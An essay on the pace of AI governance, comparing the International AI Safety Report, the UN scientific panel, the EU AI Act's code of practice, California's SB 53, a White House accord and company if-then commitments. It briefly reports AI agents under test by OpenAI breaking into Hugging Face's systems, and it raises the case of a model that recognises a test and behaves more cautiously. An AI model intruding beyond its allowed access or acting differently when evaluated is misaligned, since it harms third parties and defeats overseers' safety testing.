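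Rules that produce evidence are a partial solution when officials don't yet know how dangerous a technology is. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce safety evaluations, public disclosures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Officials need less evidence to justify such rules, since they are fairly cheap and provide useful information whether the danger is large or small. But a disclosure rule alone doesn't stop a company from releasing a model after reporting a danger.

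### A yearly report on a technology that changes monthly

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to get a shared account of the science. More than 100 experts contribute. A team of over 30 writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafts it, and outside specialists comment on early versions. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations then review a combined draft, as do senior academics, campaign groups and companies, including some whose models the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to accept.

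The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. This probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to take part, and it keeps judgements of fact apart from judgements of value. It also means no minister has to accept or reject anything. Bengio and colleagues list 29 nations that nominated a representative for the 2026 edition, including China but not the United States, though American developers produced almost two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024.

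The first edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In between, the team began publishing shorter updates. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explained that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, with significant changes sometimes happening within weeks.

The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) gives an idea of how much a reader of a yearly report can miss. It cites an estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. Over a year, that is growth by a factor of between

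2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

The 2026 report's figures are near the slower end. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks that take under ten minutes a year earlier.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the terms for both eleven months later. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They write a yearly report that must not prescribe policy, and their work excludes military AI.

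The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they published a preliminary report on 1 July. Governments took almost 17 months to set up the panel, which then reported in less than five. By contrast, the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. It takes that long partly because governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries.

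Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the AI panel too, but richer countries firmly opposed this. The panel is faster as a result, but governments that had no part in a report may find it easier to ignore. The United States has already objected to the panel. The Inquirer quotes an American official saying the US would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies open to authoritarian influence.

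Governments also failed to agree on detailed working rules, so the resolution does not mention voting or dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested notes of dissenting opinion, and an advisory council that could approve the report by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the first report for smoothing over disagreement and noting only that "no member endorses every point". A minister can't tell from this whether one member doubted a finding or fifteen did, which matters because informed people's estimates on this subject can differ a hundredfold.

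The panel can also publish short briefs between its yearly reports. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released an unedited assessment on 21 September, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. Still, officials had an expert account within months of the event.

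The dialogue is the weaker half of the arrangement. Governments and others meet once a year for at most two days, and two co-chairs write a summary. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the panel published its report, so delegates had little time to study it. The next is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. The co-chairs of that meeting will try to get governments to agree on priorities, which may then inform a wider UN review, but nobody has to adopt a rule at any stage.

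### The EU's law and its code of practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply a year later. For the most capable models, these duties include assessing and reducing serious risks. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by a British security institute, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

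Some of that time happened to be useful. The 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. The institutions were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added some. If the EU had passed the law in eighteen months, it would have regulated the wrong things and then needed another law.

The Act left the details for the most capable models to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code over about nine months and three drafts, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They published it in July 2025, ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began to apply. Signing is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

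Other parts of the Act have been delayed longer. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready, so the EU postponed most of these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Legislators had set a firm date for the rules without making sure that the standards committees could finish in time.

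### California's second attempt

California provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risks, SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. Exactly a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The two bills differ a good deal:

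| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
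| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, rather than prohibiting conduct as SB 1047 would have. This fits the idea of gathering evidence first.

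The delay postponed incident reporting and whistleblower protection by a year, to January 2026. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies took these precautions without a Californian law. The delay left the state with less information and less protection against a catastrophe that year, but no catastrophe is known to have followed.

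People who think SB 1047 was the better bill have more reason to regret its contents than the lost year. Suppose it would have prevented an amount of harm *a* each year, and SB 53 prevents *b*, starting a year later. Over *n* years the shortfall is

*na* − (*n* − 1)*b* = *n*(*a* − *b*) + *b*

The first term comes from the weaker rules and the second from the delay. If *a* is 10, *b* is 6 and *n* is 5, the weaker rules account for 20 and the delay for 6. With *n* at 5, the delay would matter more than the weaker rules only if SB 53 were more than five-sixths as protective as SB 1047. Opponents of SB 1047 would dispute the premise, since they expected the bill to discourage developers from publishing model weights and thought society would lose more than it gained.

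The expert group's contribution is harder to judge. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, led the group. It published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished the report in June. The report recommended more transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment. In July Wiener expanded SB 53, which had been a much narrower bill, and said he was drawing on the report.

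But SB 1047 had already included most of these ideas. SB 53 did not require outside assessment, the recommendation that companies had most reason to dislike. In his veto message, Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same limit and adds a revenue test. If the group's reasoning had decided the outcome, we would expect SB 53 to address that objection at least in part.

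Bargaining explains the result about as well as the experts' deliberation does. Wiener dropped the provisions that companies had fought hardest, and Anthropic then endorsed the bill. In New York, legislators passed a stricter bill in June 2025 without an expert group, and the governor signed it that December only after they agreed to bring it close to California's law. The experts may have contributed by giving Newsom a respectable explanation of what had changed, which made it easier for him to sign a bill, rather than by working out the right policy.

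The expert group's deliberations caused little delay. California's legislative session had ended before the veto, so an ordinary replacement bill could not have passed until 2025 anyway.

### The White House accord

The American federal government has relied on agreements with companies. At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

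On 3 December, the companies and a White House task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

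Four months from signature to standards is very fast compared with the EU. This speed was easier to achieve because the accord leaves so much open. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the companies are to hire them a month before the standards are due. The companies have promised to meet the accord's dates but are not legally required to, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

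The same government has also acted within the release schedule of individual models. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request while officials assessed what it could do, then released it to the public on 9 July. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of concerns about cyberattacks. These requests were interim safeguards that gave officials time to act.

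Outsiders can't judge how well officials use that time. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the confidential, voluntary framework under which the government reviews new models. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a test for dangerous abilities may describe how to use them. But the government could publish the criteria and the time limit without publishing the tests.

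### How the procedures compare

| Body | Who takes part | Time taken | Private judgements first? | Dissent published? | Must a decision follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts; nominees of over 30 countries and organisations | About a year per edition | No; reviewers comment on a shared draft | The rules for the first edition allowed it | No |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Almost 17 months to set up, under 5 to report | No rule | Only a general disclaimer | No |
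| EU code of practice | Independent experts; nearly 1,000 participants | About 9 months | No; written comments on drafts | No, but companies can refuse to sign | Signing is optional; the Act is binding |
| California expert group | Three leaders and other academics | Under 9 months | No published rule | No | No |
| White House accord | Six companies and officials | About 4 months from signature to the last deadline | Unknown | No | Companies have dates but no legal duty |

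Experts wrote each of the documents in the table within about a year. Most of the delay came before they started, while governments argued about whether to set up a body and who should control it, or afterwards, while lawmakers turned the advice into law. Shorter meetings would therefore save little time. Governments would save more by keeping a standing body, as the UN now does, and by deciding in advance who must respond to its reports and by when.

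The fourth column shows a missed opportunity that would be easier to correct. Reviewers who comment on a shared draft have seen somebody else's answer before giving their own, which the Delphi and IDEA methods are designed to prevent. The UN's panel could ask its 40 members for probabilities on a few important questions before drafting begins, then publish the spread of answers. That would take perhaps a day of each member's time. The 2026 safety report went some way towards this by including forecasts of AI capabilities that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

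The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* summarises the procedures for the first edition, which are a model for bodies that want to record dissent. Writers were to explain where and why experts disagreed, and could note dissenting views if differences remained.

### Asking the public

Experts and companies dominate all of these bodies. Governments sometimes also consult ordinary citizens, who usually hear from specialists before they discuss the issue. In 2026 Nesta, a British research foundation, tested whether the specialist needs to be there and reported the results in *We dropped the expert Q&A from half our workshops. It barely mattered*.

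The trial covered 36 workshops on the use of AI in public services, with 280 people broadly representative of the UK. Everyone watched nine short videos that independent experts had checked for balance. Half the workshops, chosen at random, also had a live session in which people could question an AI expert. The live session made no detectable difference to how good the deliberation was, how effective participants thought it was, or how much their attitudes changed. In both halves, attitudes to AI in public services became more favourable by 0.39 points on a five-point scale.

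Enjoyment rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale with the live session (*p* = 0.27). This implies a 95% range of roughly −0.15 to 0.55 for the true effect, so the trial rules out a large gain in enjoyment but not a small one. Ratings of deliberation quality averaged 4.76 out of 5, which left hardly any room for improvement.

Nesta did not measure whether people became better informed or reasoned better, so the result doesn't show that expert sessions are useless for learning. It had also researched beforehand what participants would want to ask, and the videos answered many of those questions. A government that prepared less carefully might need the expert more. The trial is still encouraging for a government in a hurry, because it can show a good set of videos at many meetings at once instead of sending an expert to each.

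Public deliberation can affect policy when somebody has promised to respond to it. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge, spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. It recommended a much more liberal law than most politicians had supported. Parliament had agreed beforehand to send the report to a special committee, which accepted most of it. Voters removed the constitutional ban in May 2018 by 66% to 34%, and a new law followed that December. Public opinion was already moving in that direction, so the assembly did not cause the whole change, but its recommendations can be traced through each stage.

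The Federation of American Scientists gives a smaller example from Buckinghamshire, England, where the health authority promised to carry out a citizens' jury's recommendations on treating back pain, and did. The federation puts the cost of a citizens' jury, which usually lasts two to four days, at about $20,000, compared with $5.5 million for a citizens' assembly. Public deliberation on AI seems to have produced nothing as easy to trace, though Nesta's workshops suggest that citizens don't find the subject too difficult. Few governments have promised in advance to use the results.

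### Slow bodies and hasty rules

The pace of AI is the strongest evidence that these bodies are too slow. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The UN's second dialogue will discuss priorities that same year, and the EU's postponed rules will take effect at the end of it. Even if the forecasters are wrong by several years, a law that takes five years to draft and enforce will have been written for an earlier generation of systems.

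The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, seems to share this worry. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this would involve common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking risks, and that he wanted countries to use the panel and the dialogue to build that cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the dialogue meets only once within his one-year deadline, for two days at most.

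Governments have occasionally acted that quickly. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they adopted a convention in September that requires countries to notify others of such accidents, and it came into force in October. The agreement was narrow, and the disaster had just shown governments why they needed it. A similar duty to report serious AI incidents might be possible within a year. Limits on what companies may build would be much harder to agree on, since the countries with the leading companies have the most to lose.

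But hasty rules can outlast the reasons for them. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members had little time to examine its new surveillance powers, so they set 16 of them to expire after four years. In 2006 Congress made 14 of those permanent. An end date lets legislators reconsider a power, but officials who have come to rely on it will argue for keeping it.

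A hasty AI rule is most likely to become outdated through its definitions. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both identify the most powerful models partly by the computing power used to train them, and developers have since found other ways to improve models. Both laws partly allow for this. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and a Californian agency must recommend updates to the definitions each year. Legislators can therefore act early with less risk if they write the duty into law and leave the threshold to a body that can revise it quickly.

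Delay is hardest to defend for rules requiring disclosure, testing and reporting, because a government can repeal them easily and they provide evidence for later decisions. Haste is more dangerous with bans, licences and rules that create a group with an interest in keeping them.

Advocates of a pause want to halt the technology rather than speed up deliberation. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Thousands signed, including Bengio, but no leading company paused. Six months would also have been too short for the bodies in the table. The Californian group and the EU code's drafters each needed more than eight months, even though they had a mandate from the start.

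The institute organised a second statement in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The 2015 summit on gene-edited babies set similar conditions, and in both cases nobody has the job of deciding when scientists agree or how much public support is enough. The UN's panel could perhaps judge whether scientists agree, but only if it published how its members disagreed.

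The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be fatal unless governments prevent it, has drafted a more specific treaty. It would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model and have governments monitor large collections of AI chips. These limits are easier to check than a promise not to build something dangerous, but the United States and China would have to agree to them and accept inspection of an industry both consider vital. The UN's process and the White House accord fall far short of such an agreement.

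### If-then commitments

Companies have adopted if-then commitments, a version of the triggers that let people deliberate before a danger arrives. A company says in advance that if a model reaches a certain ability, it will apply certain safeguards or hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of which contain such commitments. Magic, a small developer, promised that if its models passed set scores on capability tests, it would test them for dangerous abilities and apply safeguards, or halt development. The South Korean company Naver said it would not deploy systems it rated as high risk.

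These commitments have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. It was sensible to act without proof because the tests were uncertain. Without the policy, staff would have had to argue about the principle in the weeks before a release, with money at stake.

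One weakness is that the company decides what the trigger is, whether the model has reached it and whether to keep the promise. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Both companies had reasons, since a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But a commitment is weak if the company can change the trigger when keeping to it becomes difficult. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

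The triggers are often vague. Unlike safety rules for aircraft or nuclear power stations, the frameworks seldom set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They focus on a few dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and cover others, such as unlawful surveillance, in less detail. If a model recognises a test and behaves more cautiously than usual, the company may never learn that the model has passed the threshold.

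Timing is a further difficulty. Suppose a company tests its models every six months, and the relevant ability doubles every four to seven months. Between one test and the next, the ability can grow by a factor of

2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

The company should therefore set the trigger at about a third of the level it considers dangerous, because if it waited for the dangerous level, it would start work too late. If it then needs another six months to build the safeguards, the trigger should be at about an eighth.

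Governments could fix some of this without writing the triggers themselves. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, so California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own. The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could check whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were in place. To be useful, these checks would have to be finished before the company releases the model, but the accord doesn't require that.
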